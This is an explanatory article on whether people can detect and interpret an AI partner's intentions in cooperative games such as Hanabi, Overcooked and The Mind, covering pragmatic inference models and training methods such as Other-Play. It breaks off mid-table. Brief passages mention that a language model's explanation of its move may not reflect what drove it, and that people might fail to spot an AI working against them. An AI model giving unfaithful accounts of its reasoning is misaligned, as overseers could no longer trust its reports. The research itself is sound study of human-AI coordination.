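# Whether people can detect and interpret an AI partner's intentions in cooperative games

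## What it means to read an AI partner's intentions in a game

In a cooperative game, the players share a goal and usually a score, so neither can do well unless the pair does. When one player is an AI program, the human player has to infer the purpose of the program's moves by working out whether a hint, a step or a pause carries a message and, if so, which one. Researchers study this problem with small games, most of which restrict what the players may tell each other.

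The card game Hanabi is the standard example. Two players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and each stack must run from 1 to 5. Each player sees the other's hand but not their own. Suppose a person sees no red cards on the table or in the AI partner's hand, and the AI uses its turn to hint that exactly one of the person's five cards is red. The person still doesn't know the card's number. The red stack must start with a 1, and only three of the deck's ten red cards are 1s. On those facts alone, playing the card would fail seven times in ten, and each failed play loses the pair one of its three lives. But hints are scarce, so the person has to work out whether the AI gave this one to mean "play this card".

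In this one turn, the person may or may not notice that the hint had a purpose beyond telling them the colour. If they do notice, they may read the purpose correctly or mistake "keep this for later" for "play this". They may then act on their reading or decide that the risk is too high. Separately, they may like the partner or find it exasperating. Noticing, reading, acting and liking are easy to confuse because a study that measures one of them can seem to have measured the others.

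### Why the four questions come apart

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013), which builds on the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark, divides communication into four levels: a speaker opens a channel to a listener, the listener picks up a signal, the listener works out what the signal means, and the listener takes up the joint activity the speaker has proposed. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (2021) explains that each level depends on all the lower ones. So if the listener does what the speaker asked, the speaker can conclude that the listener also heard and understood.

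In a game, a person's action is not reliable evidence that they understood their partner's intention. A person may play the hinted red card because an earlier hint had already shown it to be a 1, or out of impatience, and the play succeeds either way. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) makes a similar point about Hanabi. When a player's cards succeed more often than the stated facts predict, this does not by itself show that the player used the extra information in the partner's choices, because a partner who happens to hint at playable cards can produce the same result. The paper also uses a distinction from earlier work on communication between artificial agents. In positive signalling, a sender's messages depend on what the sender sees or does; in positive listening, the messages change what the receiver does. One can occur without the other. Nor is inaction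 reliable evidence that a person missed the intention, since they may understand that a hint means "play this" and still decline because the pair has only one life left.

Noticing is listed separately because a receiver sometimes has to discover that there is a signal at all. In The Psychologist, Thomas Scott-Phillips gives the example of tilting a coffee cup to ask for a refill. The tilt has to show both that he wants coffee and that he is trying to communicate, not just moving his cup. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, studied this with a game in which two people interact only through networked computers and nothing distinguishes communicative behaviour from other behaviour.

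Liking is an attitude toward the partner and is separate from the chain from signal to action. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) recorded the team's score and separately asked people to rate statements about trust, comfort and teamwork. One statement, "I understand the agent's intentions," falls between two of the questions because it records whether people felt that they understood, and a person can be confident and wrong. The more recent *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) aims to improve such ratings by developing questionnaire scales for how cooperative a partner seems, using Hanabi among other tasks. Better scales will measure people's impressions more reliably, but they won't show whether those impressions are correct.

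### The games

In *Hanabi*, a player uses each turn to play a card, discard a card or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand; at least one card must match. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. Playing a card that does not fit its stack is a misplay; the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. The third misplay ends the game. Otherwise, the game ends when all the stacks are complete, or after each player has taken one more turn once the deck runs out.

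The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Discarding a 5 therefore puts a point permanently out of reach, so a hint may sensibly mean "do not throw this away". The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules a team that loses its third life scores zero, but Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, note that much research instead counts the cards already played, so scores from different studies are not always comparable. They also calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of every card it needs, so good players have to infer more from a hint than it states.

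*Overcooked* is a video game about a shared kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and deliver it, as often as they can before time runs out. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. There are no hints, so the players must read each other's plans from movement. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) separates two demands on the cooks. They must avoid bumping into each other, and they must divide the subtasks so that they don't both fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking. Carroll and colleagues describe how the second can fail. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the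 AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best plan is for them to swap jobs, because the layout favours the person for onions and the AI for deliveries. But the person is evidently going for a dish, and if the AI still expects them to follow the best plan, both end up heading for dishes. A person can misread the AI in the same way.

*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) uses a two-player version of the card game *The Mind*, with a deck numbered from 1 to 100. Each player gets one card at level one, two at level two, and so on up to level ten. Together they must play all the cards in ascending order. There are no turns, and the players may not talk, gesture or signal in any way. Playing a card while the partner still holds a lower one is an error, and the lower cards then go down automatically. Besides the cards already played,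 the only information that passes between the players is how long each one waits. If the last card was a 20 and the partner has waited a while, the partner probably does not hold a 21.

In the tangram game, the players may talk freely, but the figures they have to talk about are hard to describe. Tangrams are made from simple geometric shapes, and they resemble several things at once. One player, the director, describes a figure, perhaps as "the one that looks like an angel with a stick", and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. *Collaboration on reference to objects that are not mutually known* summarises the original 1986 experiment, in which two people each had a set of figures hidden from the other, and one had to get the other to arrange them in the right order. Later versions run online. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), the director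 sees one of twelve figures highlighted and types into a chat box, the matcher clicks on a figure, and both then learn whether the choice was right. Because the same figures keep coming back, a pair can settle on a name for each one.

The importance of noticing a signal, as opposed to interpreting it, varies by game. A Hanabi hint is a message by rule, so a player can hardly overlook it but may not realize that it meant more than it stated. In Overcooked, a step to the left may be a message, part of a plan that the other player would benefit from recognizing, or nothing important. In The Mind, every second of silence can be informative, whether or not the partner intends it to be. With tangrams, players easily notice the message, and nearly all the difficulty is in interpreting it.

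### Literal content, implicature and convention

The literal content of a message is what it states outright under the rules of the game. In the Hanabi turn described earlier, the literal content is that this card is red and the other four are not.

An implicature is what the receiver infers from the sender's choice of one message over another. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend asks a woman whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. She means that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. Grice held that people can make such inferences because they expect one another to follow certain maxims. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) applies two of these maxims to the game: a hint should be relevant to what the player can do now, and it should not be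 ambiguous or obscure.

Bard and colleagues give a Hanabi example of how much a player can infer from a partner's choice of hint. A player holds two 1s, a red one that is playable and a yellow one that is not. The partner could tell the player which cards are 1s, but instead says which card is red. The player doesn't know that the red card is a 1, but can reason that the partner would have little reason to mention it unless it were playable. The player may even infer, because the partner avoided naming the number, that another of their cards is a 1 that isn't currently playable.

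The same reasoning can mislead. Eger and colleagues imagine a player with four red cards, none of them playable. A partner that chooses hints only for the information they give might well point out all four, since that tells the player a lot. A human player is likely to assume the hint had an immediate use and play one of the cards, acting on an intention the partner did not have.

A convention is a shared rule, stated or unstated, for reading meaning beyond the literal content. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, follow the philosopher David Lewis, who defines a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem when other solutions would have worked as well. Carroll and colleagues mention AI agents that had trained together at Hanabi and developed a code in which "red" or "yellow" meant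 that the partner's newest card was playable. Another pair of colours would have worked as well, so a person could not infer the rule from the first hint by good sense alone. Human players also have codes, but many are public. Fukushima and Puphal point to an online community that publishes its system and teaches it to newcomers.

In practice, implicature and convention overlap. Experienced players use a move called the finesse, which Bard and colleagues explain with three players. The first tells the third, "you have a 2". The third player's 2 is red and cannot be played yet, but they are likely to mistake it for the white 2, which can. The second player foresees this mistake and wonders why the first would invite it. The only sensible explanation is that the second player holds the red 1, which they cannot see, and should play it at once. A clever beginner could work that out by reasoning.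 Knowing which unseen card to play also takes a convention, such as that it will be the one most recently drawn. Fukushima and Puphal use the term indirect reference for hints of this kind, which point to a card other than the one they describe.

### What "intention" means when the partner is a program

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Bard and colleagues give the example of a driver who cannot see a pedestrian crossing the road but infers that one is there because the other cars have stopped. Some researchers use the term mutual theory of mind when both partners reason about each other in this way. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies the idea to people and AI agents working in an Overcooked kitchen.

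An intention, in the sense that these games can test, is the goal or plan that best explains a move, including the goal of getting the partner to understand or do something. Eger and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat a complex system as working towards goals whenever it behaves more or less rationally, and that they forgive many lapses. Treating the system this way is useful because it helps people predict what the system will do. Researchers disagree about whether such a system really has intentions. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, note that many authors deny that language models have communicative intent. The game experiments do not settle that dispute, and they do not need to. Yang and colleagues, for example, define the partner's "mental state" in The Mind as only its private knowledge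 of its own cards.

It is still difficult in practice to tell whether a person has read an AI's intention correctly, and how to check depends on how the AI works.

A rule-based agent follows handwritten rules. The Hanabi agent of Eger and colleagues labels each card in the person's hand "play", "discard", "may discard" or "keep", and then looks for a hint that should lead the person to take those actions. Such an agent has a definite intention, which a researcher can look up in its program. Yang and colleagues also paired their participants with rule-based partners, partly because measuring how people adapt to a partner requires knowing the partner's strategy.

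A learned agent gets its policy, its way of choosing moves, from training. This is usually reinforcement learning, in which the program plays many games and adjusts towards whatever raises the score, often with copies of itself as partners (self-play). *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* instead used an agent that had learned Hanabi by playing with a rule-based one. The policy is typically stored in a neural network with no list of intentions to consult, so the researcher has to infer what a hint is for from when the agent gives it and what the agent does afterwards, roughly as a human player does, but with more data.

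The third group is large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They are also trained, but mainly on text rather than on the game being played, and they take part by reading a description of the situation and replying. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same tangram instructions as their human players, plus directions for formatting its answers. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests 17 language models as Hanabi players and also trains a small one further on Hanabi data, so this group overlaps with learned agents. A language model can at least produce an explanation for a move when asked, but the explanation may not match what actually drove the move.

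### When interests are fully shared

In all four games, the partners succeed or fail together. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes Overcooked as a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the same reward for every soup. Carroll and colleagues contrast such games with zero-sum ones, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and use a small example to show why misjudging the other player matters more in the cooperative case. In their zero-sum game, an AI that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In their common-payoff game, the AI aims for 8 points by counting on the human to make the best choice, but the human chooses otherwise and both get 1.

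Many games fall between these two, with players who share some interests but may each gain by defecting. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Reading intentions is harder in such games because a friendly signal may be a lie. In Hanabi or The Mind, a partner that plays for the score gains nothing by deceiving, so a puzzling hint suggests that the partner is clumsy, that it is using an unfamiliar code, or that the receiver made a mistake. Success at reading a partner in these two games is therefore not evidence that people could spot an AI working against them.

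Shared interests also do not guarantee communication. Bard and colleagues point out that a team can settle into a state in which players neither put meaning into their hints nor look for it in others' hints. No player gains by changing alone, because teammates would ignore the new signals and their own hints carry no meaning.

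## How an intention can be inferred from a move

A person who receives a hint in Hanabi sees only the hint and must infer the partner's reason for giving it. In most formal accounts of this inference, the person considers each purpose the partner might have had, asks how likely the partner would have been to make this move for that purpose, and favours the purposes that make the move likely.

### Working back from a plan

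Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, apply this reasoning to movement. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will reach it. An observer starts with the actions and works out the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. P(actions | goal) is how probable the observed actions would be for someone who had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal and divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

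To estimate P(actions | goal), the observer assumes that the other party acts more or less rationally. In the model, every step carries a penalty until the agent reaches the goal, and the agent usually, but not always, takes the route with the lower total penalty. A parameter sets how reliably it does so. One detour is strong evidence against a goal if the agent is very reliable, but any single step is weak evidence if the agent wanders a lot.

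In one experiment, how people interpreted a move depended on what else the mover could have done. Sixteen people watched animations of dots, described to them as aliens, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused before the alien reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall in the alien's way had a gap. When an alien walked around such a wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The alien's latest steps were consistent with both goals, and when the wall was solid, people rated A and B about equally likely after the same path.

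The best-fitting model allowed the alien to change goals occasionally, and the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal, because it treated every change of direction as noise.

The participants knew from the instructions that each alien's goal was A, B or C, so the experiment tested how they interpreted an intention, not whether they could detect one. They also only watched, but a cook in Overcooked needs the same kind of inference to guess whether a partner walking past the onions is going for a dish. To predict the partner's next step, the cook can weight the step each goal would call for by that goal's current probability. The same rule can also be applied when the evidence is a wait, as in a Bayesian model of The Mind.

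### Working back from a message

Unlike a walk across the kitchen, a hint is meant for someone else to interpret. Grice's maxims describe what listeners expect of a cooperative speaker, and the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model expresses a version of that expectation in formulas. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes the basic model as three layers of inference. These are easiest to follow in an example like those in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012). A blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table. The speaker may use one word, and says "blue".

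The bottom layer is a literal listener, who considers only which objects the word fits. If |word| stands for the number of those objects, then for each of them

L0(object | word) = 1 / |word|

"Blue" fits two objects, so each gets a probability of 1/2.

The middle layer is a speaker who wants to leave that listener in as little doubt as possible, and so favours words that fit fewer objects:

S(word | object) = (1 / |word|) ÷ (the sum of 1 / |word′| over all the words that fit the object)

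A speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" a third of the time, because "blue" fits two objects and "circle" fits one. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects.

At the top is the pragmatic listener, who reasons about this speaker:

L1(object | word) ∝ S(word | object) × P(object)

If the objects were equally likely to begin with, the blue square ends up with a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle with 0.4. The listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word for it.

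The last formula is the inverse-planning formula with an object in place of the goal and a word in place of the actions. RSA adds the middle layer, in which the speaker chooses a word by imagining how a listener will interpret it. By contrast, an alien in the maze walks as it would if nobody were watching. Theorists can add more layers, and level-k models of what people believe about an AI's goal vary the number of layers.

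Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and divided them into three groups. The first bet on which word a speaker would choose for an object. The second was told only that the speaker had used an unknown word, and bet on which object the speaker meant. These bets supplied P(object), a measure of how much each object stood out before anyone described it. The third group was told the actual word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated with the third group's bets at 0.99, or at 0.87 after excluding predictions of 0 or 100 per cent, where the literal meaning alone determines the answer.

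Those participants each answered one question and had no partner. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018) studied pairs who had to cooperate over several turns. Both players saw the same coloured shapes, but one saw a letter on each shape and the other saw a digit. They had to find the shape with a given letter and digit, such as B2, using messages of one or two words. In 1,680 games, a model that included reasoning about the partner's strategy predicted people's moves better than the same model without it.

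Applying RSA to Hanabi requires the receiver of a hint to know which other hints the partner could have given, what the partner would have given up by choosing each one, and what the partner wants the receiver to do. A person who has played only with people may get all three wrong when the partner is a program.

### Recognising a signal

RSA starts from a word that everyone already recognises as a signal. In the game that Scott-Phillips and colleagues designed to study signalhood, the players had no agreed signals. Each player steered a stick man around a box of four coloured squares. Both could see both stick men move, but each saw the colours only in their own box. They scored a point when they finished on the same colour. Players therefore had to use the same movements to reach a square and to communicate with their partner.

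Most of the successful pairs developed a code gradually. They began by going to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it. Eventually a player had no red square and moved in a way that served no purpose as travel, such as running back and forth along one side or looping around the whole box. The partner, who expected a direct trip to red, took this to mean "no red here" and tried another colour. After enough rounds, the pair agreed on which colour to try next, and the odd movement became the signal for that colour.

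Of 24 pairs, 17 tried to signal with a repeated movement of this kind. The partner understood in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that had none. Pairs sorted themselves into these groups, so those with a default colour may simply have been better at coordinating. However, a comparison that the researchers controlled also suggests that a default colour helps. Seven of 12 pairs managed to communicate in one version of the game. Only two of 12 did so in another version, where a colour that had just scored was never available to both players in the next round, which made a default colour useless by itself.

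Inverse planning may explain why the default colour helped. A loop around the box is a poor route to any square, so someone who expects efficient travel has reason to consider whether the loop is meant to tell them something, while someone with no expectation sees only wandering. By the same reasoning, if an AI partner often moves oddly for no purpose, people will find it hard to tell its deliberate detours from its mistakes.

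### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose a person in Hanabi holds the hinted red card from the earlier example, which on the stated facts is playable with probability 0.30. Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that a purposeful partner would give this hint with probability 0.6 if the card is playable and 0.2 if it is not. The person can then calculate:

- playable, and hinted: 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18
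- not playable, and hinted: 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14
- probability that the card is playable, given the hint: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14) ≈ 0.56

The hint raises the odds from poor to slightly better than even, but only if the partner chooses hints this way. The table keeps the card the same and varies the partner's habits and the person's assumptions about them.

| How the partner gives this hint | What the person assumes | Person's estimate | True chance |
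|---|---|---|---|
| More often if the card is playable (0.6 against 0.2) | The same | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Equally often either way | More often if playable | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| More often if playable | Equally often either way | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| More often if not playable (0.2 against 0.6) | More often if playable | 0.56 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the person reads a purpose into a hint that had none and is overconfident by 26 points. If they play such cards whenever the odds look better than even, they will expect 44 failures in 100 plays but have 70. In the third row, the person makes the opposite mistake. They ignore a purposeful hint, underestimate the card by the same 26 points and keep it, so the pair has wasted a scarce hint token. In the last row, the partner does have a purpose, such as "keep this for later", but the person assumes the wrong code and would have done better to use only the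 hint's literal content.

Each row uses one ratio, the probability of the hint when the card is playable divided by its probability when it isn't. For a purposeful partner, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, so the person multiplies the odds that the card is playable by three, from 3:7 to 9:7. If the partner's real ratio is 1, the odds should not change. A person can therefore reason without error and still be wrong if the partner doesn't choose signals the way the person assumes.

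Often the reader does not know which kind of partner they have. Suppose they think a purposeful partner and an indifferent one are equally likely, and that both would give this hint equally often overall. Their estimate should then be about 0.43, halfway between the estimates for the two kinds of partner. Detecting an intention and interpreting it are separate questions, but both affect the decision to play.

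People adjust their assumptions to the speaker. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, compared children and adults as speakers. Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2024), summarising that work, report that people very often took a message literally when they believed it came from a four-year-old. They add that this goes further than the theory recommends. Even a speaker who picks true messages at random has fewer to choose from in some situations than in others, and a listener can learn something from that. Someone who assumes that an AI partner is too simple to mean anything may likewise discard useful information. Designers can also try to make the AI fit people's assumptions, for instance with Off-Belief Learning, a training method meant to keep agents from developing private codes.

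### Signalling without listening, and listening without signalling

This fit combines positive signalling, in which messages are informative, with positive listening, in which the receiver responds to them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) defined both terms in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* for AI agents that learn to communicate with one another.

An agent's messages can reveal what it will do next even when its partner ignores them. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents, whose interests only partly overlapped, on small games. The agents could exchange messages before each picked an action, and the two actions together determined the rewards. When the rewards changed every round, the agents' messages came to predict their own next actions, as if announcing a plan. But in 89 per cent of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, changing the message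 had almost no effect on what the other agent did.

The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so nothing an agent sent could be useful. The messages agents sent still predicted their actions about as well as before, because each agent used one neural network to choose both its action and its message. The distinctions the network drew between situations to choose actions also affected its messages. When the agents used separate networks, the relationship almost disappeared.

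A Hanabi agent's hints could be related to playable cards by a similar accident, and a person who noticed the pattern would still benefit from it. The second row of the table shows the reverse, listening without signalling. The hint changes what the person does but carries no information about whether the card is playable.

Lowe and colleagues recommend testing whether a receiver is listening by keeping the situation fixed, changing only the message, and seeing whether the receiver acts differently. Counting which actions follow which messages can fail to detect listening. In Hanabi, the hint "red" may mean that the player should play the card in one situation and keep it in another. Over many games, the counts might show no link between that hint and either action, even for a player who reads it correctly every time.

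Researchers have since defined positive listening both more strictly and more loosely. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter version. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, also counts a receiver that processes a message and then disregards it. By the survey's definition, a person who understands a hint but thinks the play is too risky is still listening, though a record of their moves may not show it.

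### Coordination without reasoning about minds

In all of the accounts so far, people reason to some extent about their partner's purposes, but much simpler habits could produce much of the same play. A person might learn that cards hinted as red are usually playable, and then play them without asking why the partner gave the hint.

Baker and colleagues tested a shortcut that takes the goal to be whichever object the alien last moved towards. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.96, against 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model. The two made similar predictions on most trials and differed mainly when the alien's latest steps were ambiguous but its earlier path was not. On those trials, people's ratings were closer to the inverse-planning predictions. The default colour in the stick-man game is another shortcut. Pairs that shared a default scored above chance before either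 player had signalled anything.

Some researchers argue that tracking another person's beliefs takes too much computation for everyday conversation, a view that Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) examine in *Recipient design in human communication*. Following a simple rule can also look like consideration for the other person. In *Stick or Switch*, Rogers and Fay (2016) could predict whether a speaker describing abstract shapes to a partner would use their own description or the partner's, based on which one the speaker found more informative.

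The close fit of RSA to average bets does not show that each person reasons as the model does, either. In the example with the blue square, the model predicts an average bet of 0.6. A group in which a fifth of the people are certain of the square and everyone else splits their bet evenly would give the same average. Studies of individuals suggest that such mixtures are common. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* reports that at most about 40 per cent of participants show a deeper, second-order form of reasoning about the speaker, and cites a finding that more than a third respond as if they took messages literally. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, asked people how they had reached their answers and found that biases in commonly used test materials had inflated the scores. With better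 materials, the effect was somewhat smaller but did not disappear.

The two views could both be right. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* raises the possibility that people reason about what an unfamiliar expression means but no longer need to once it has become conventional. A Hanabi player might work out what a partner's first red hint means but respond to the tenth out of habit.

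One way to tell reasoning from habit is to change the sensible meaning of a signal before anyone has had a chance to learn the new one. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) reports such a test with 22 students. A sender could see which of three boxes held bananas and which held scorpions, and marked boxes with tokens. A receiver then chose which boxes to open. When there was one banana and one token, senders almost always marked the banana. On the critical trials there were two bananas, one scorpion and only one token. If both players knew how many bananas there were, the best use of the token was to mark the scorpion, so that the receiver would open the other two boxes. Senders did this 91 per cent of the time. Even on the first such trial, the most common response was to mark the scorpion and open the unmarked boxes, which a learned link between tokens and bananas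 cannot explain.

That result alone might reflect clever thinking about the puzzle rather than about the partner. In another condition, a wall kept the receiver from seeing the shadows that showed how many bananas there were, while the sender could still see everything. Senders then marked the scorpion only 48 per cent of the time. They evidently considered what the receiver could see, although about half of their choices still relied on knowledge that the receiver lacked.

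A similar test with an AI partner would give a person the same hint in two positions that differ only in what the partner knew or what else it could have said. Someone who reasons about the partner should interpret the two hints differently at once, whereas someone relying on a learned association should treat them alike until they learn from the results of playing the cards. The comparison has to come early in play, before people who rely on association have learned to make the same moves as people who reason.

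## Tests with simulated partners, and what they predict about people

A person can interpret a hint correctly only if they roughly understand how their partner chooses hints. Agents that learn Hanabi by self-play often choose hints in ways that no outsider would guess. Researchers can test for this problem without human players by pairing agents that trained separately, which is called cross-play.

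### Why copies develop private codes

In self-play, training rewards only the score that the two copies reach together. If they happen to start using a code like the one described earlier, in which "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, they score more, and training strengthens the habit. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning has 120 equally good versions (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Chance determines which version the agent learns, and the reward does not favour one that a newcomer could guess.

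Bard and colleagues found such differences among agents that scored about equally well. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard their fourth card. Another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. The ten best agents all averaged at least 20 points with copies of themselves, but some scored almost nothing with any of the others.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with what was then the leading self-play method for Hanabi, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, the first agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. Giving the agents an extra task in training, to predict which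 of their own cards were playable, raised their average score with one another to 17.65. The researchers think the task encouraged the agents to rely on what hints literally state.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their own remedy with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, since they can agree on it in training. Two strangers who each pick among the nine at random will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

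Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. If J is the expected score and π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, then

- self-play maximises J(π¹, π²)
- Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged

In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the colour names separately for each player at the start of every game, so one player's "red" may reach the other as "green". The hint still picks out the same cards and shows that they share a colour, so it keeps its literal content. But the players can't rely on a code in which "red" means "play your newest card", because the receiver can't tell which colour the sender named.

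Other-Play raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32, or from 17.65 to 22.07 for agents that also had the prediction task. The agents' scores with their own copies stayed at about 24. But shuffling colours cannot remove a code that treats all colours alike, and one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) identify the more general problem that several incompatible policies can tie for the best result under Other-Play, and separate training runs may pick different ones. The researchers prove that a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but point out that the method was supposed to make arbitrary tie-breaking unnecessary.

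Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, and was told nothing about either. Because some decks are much harder than others, the researchers used each deck twice, with a different person and a different agent each time. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams that lost all three lives kept the points for cards they had already played. This happened in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

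### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play scrambles some of the codes that agents might invent. Off-Belief Learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced the following year, instead controls how much an agent may read into its partner's past moves. The agent treats every past move as if a fixed policy, π₀, had made it, but it expects everyone to follow the policy it is now learning, π₁, from here on. It values a position as follows:

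V(history) = the sum, over all possible hidden cards, of P(hidden cards | history, if π₀ made the past moves) × (the expected score if everyone follows π₁ from here)

At the first level, π₀ picks moves at random. A hint from a random partner carries no information beyond its literal content, so a level-1 agent leaves the hinted red card from the earlier example at 0.30. It normally waits for a second hint that gives the number. When it gives hints, the receiver will also take them literally, so the agent learns to state the facts its partner needs.

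Splitting the past from the future matters because an agent that expected its partner to move randomly in future would have no reason to tell it anything. A small game shows this. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light, which means nothing until they agree on a code, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. She can also quit and earn 1 point. Self-play agents use the light, and when separately trained agents are paired, they win 10 points about half the time and lose 10 the other half. An agent trained to do its best with a random partner quits. Off-Belief Learning agents remove the barrier and earn 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

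The designers can then repeat the procedure. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, so it can infer something when a partner doesn't make an obviously useful move. Level 3 does the same with level 2, and so on. In theory, a given π₀ allows only one resulting policy, so different training runs should not produce different codes.

In two-player Hanabi, level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points with their own copies and 20.85 in cross-play, so a pair can score almost 21 points using only the literal content of hints. These agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. By level 4, the averages were 24.10 and 23.76. Fukushima and Puphal report that the convention gap, which is how much less often played cards fail than their literal hints predict, also grew with each level, from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to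 21.68 at level 5.

Hu and colleagues tested their agents not with people but with Clone Bot, a network trained to predict the moves in human games from an online platform. Their level-1 agents averaged 13.56 points with Clone Bot and their level-4 agents averaged 16.76, while Other-Play agents averaged 8.55. Hu and colleagues thought their agents would probably also score higher than Other-Play agents with real people, but results with Clone Bot cannot confirm this.

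### Staying close to human play

Both of those methods learn without human data. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes piKL3, which starts from about 240,000 two-player games on the site BoardGameArena. A network first learns to predict the human moves, a technique called behavioural cloning. The clone correctly predicted 64 per cent of moves in games it had not seen.

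The clone also copies people's mistakes, so the researchers combine it with a search that plays out each possible move many times and estimates the points it will lead to, Q:

P(move) ∝ P(move | human clone) × exp(Q(move) / λ)

The number λ sets how closely the agent keeps to human habits. Suppose the clone gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1. With λ at 1, the agent prefers the less likely move once its search value is about 1.8 points higher than the other's. With λ at 10, the difference has to be about 18 points.

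piKL3 uses this idea in three steps. It first generates games at several values of λ to model people of different strengths. It then trains a partner to score well with those models, with a small bonus for moves that people tend to make. Finally, during real games, it searches again before each move to avoid disastrous mistakes in positions unlike those it trained on.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers recruited 56 players through board game forums, social media and advertisements. Each played, in random order, with piKL3, a human expert and a simpler agent trained to play as well as possible with the plain clone. All the players had random usernames. The AI agents paused before moving, and paused longer when the choice was close, so that their timing would not reveal that they were AI. A team that lost its third life scored zero.

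| Players | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
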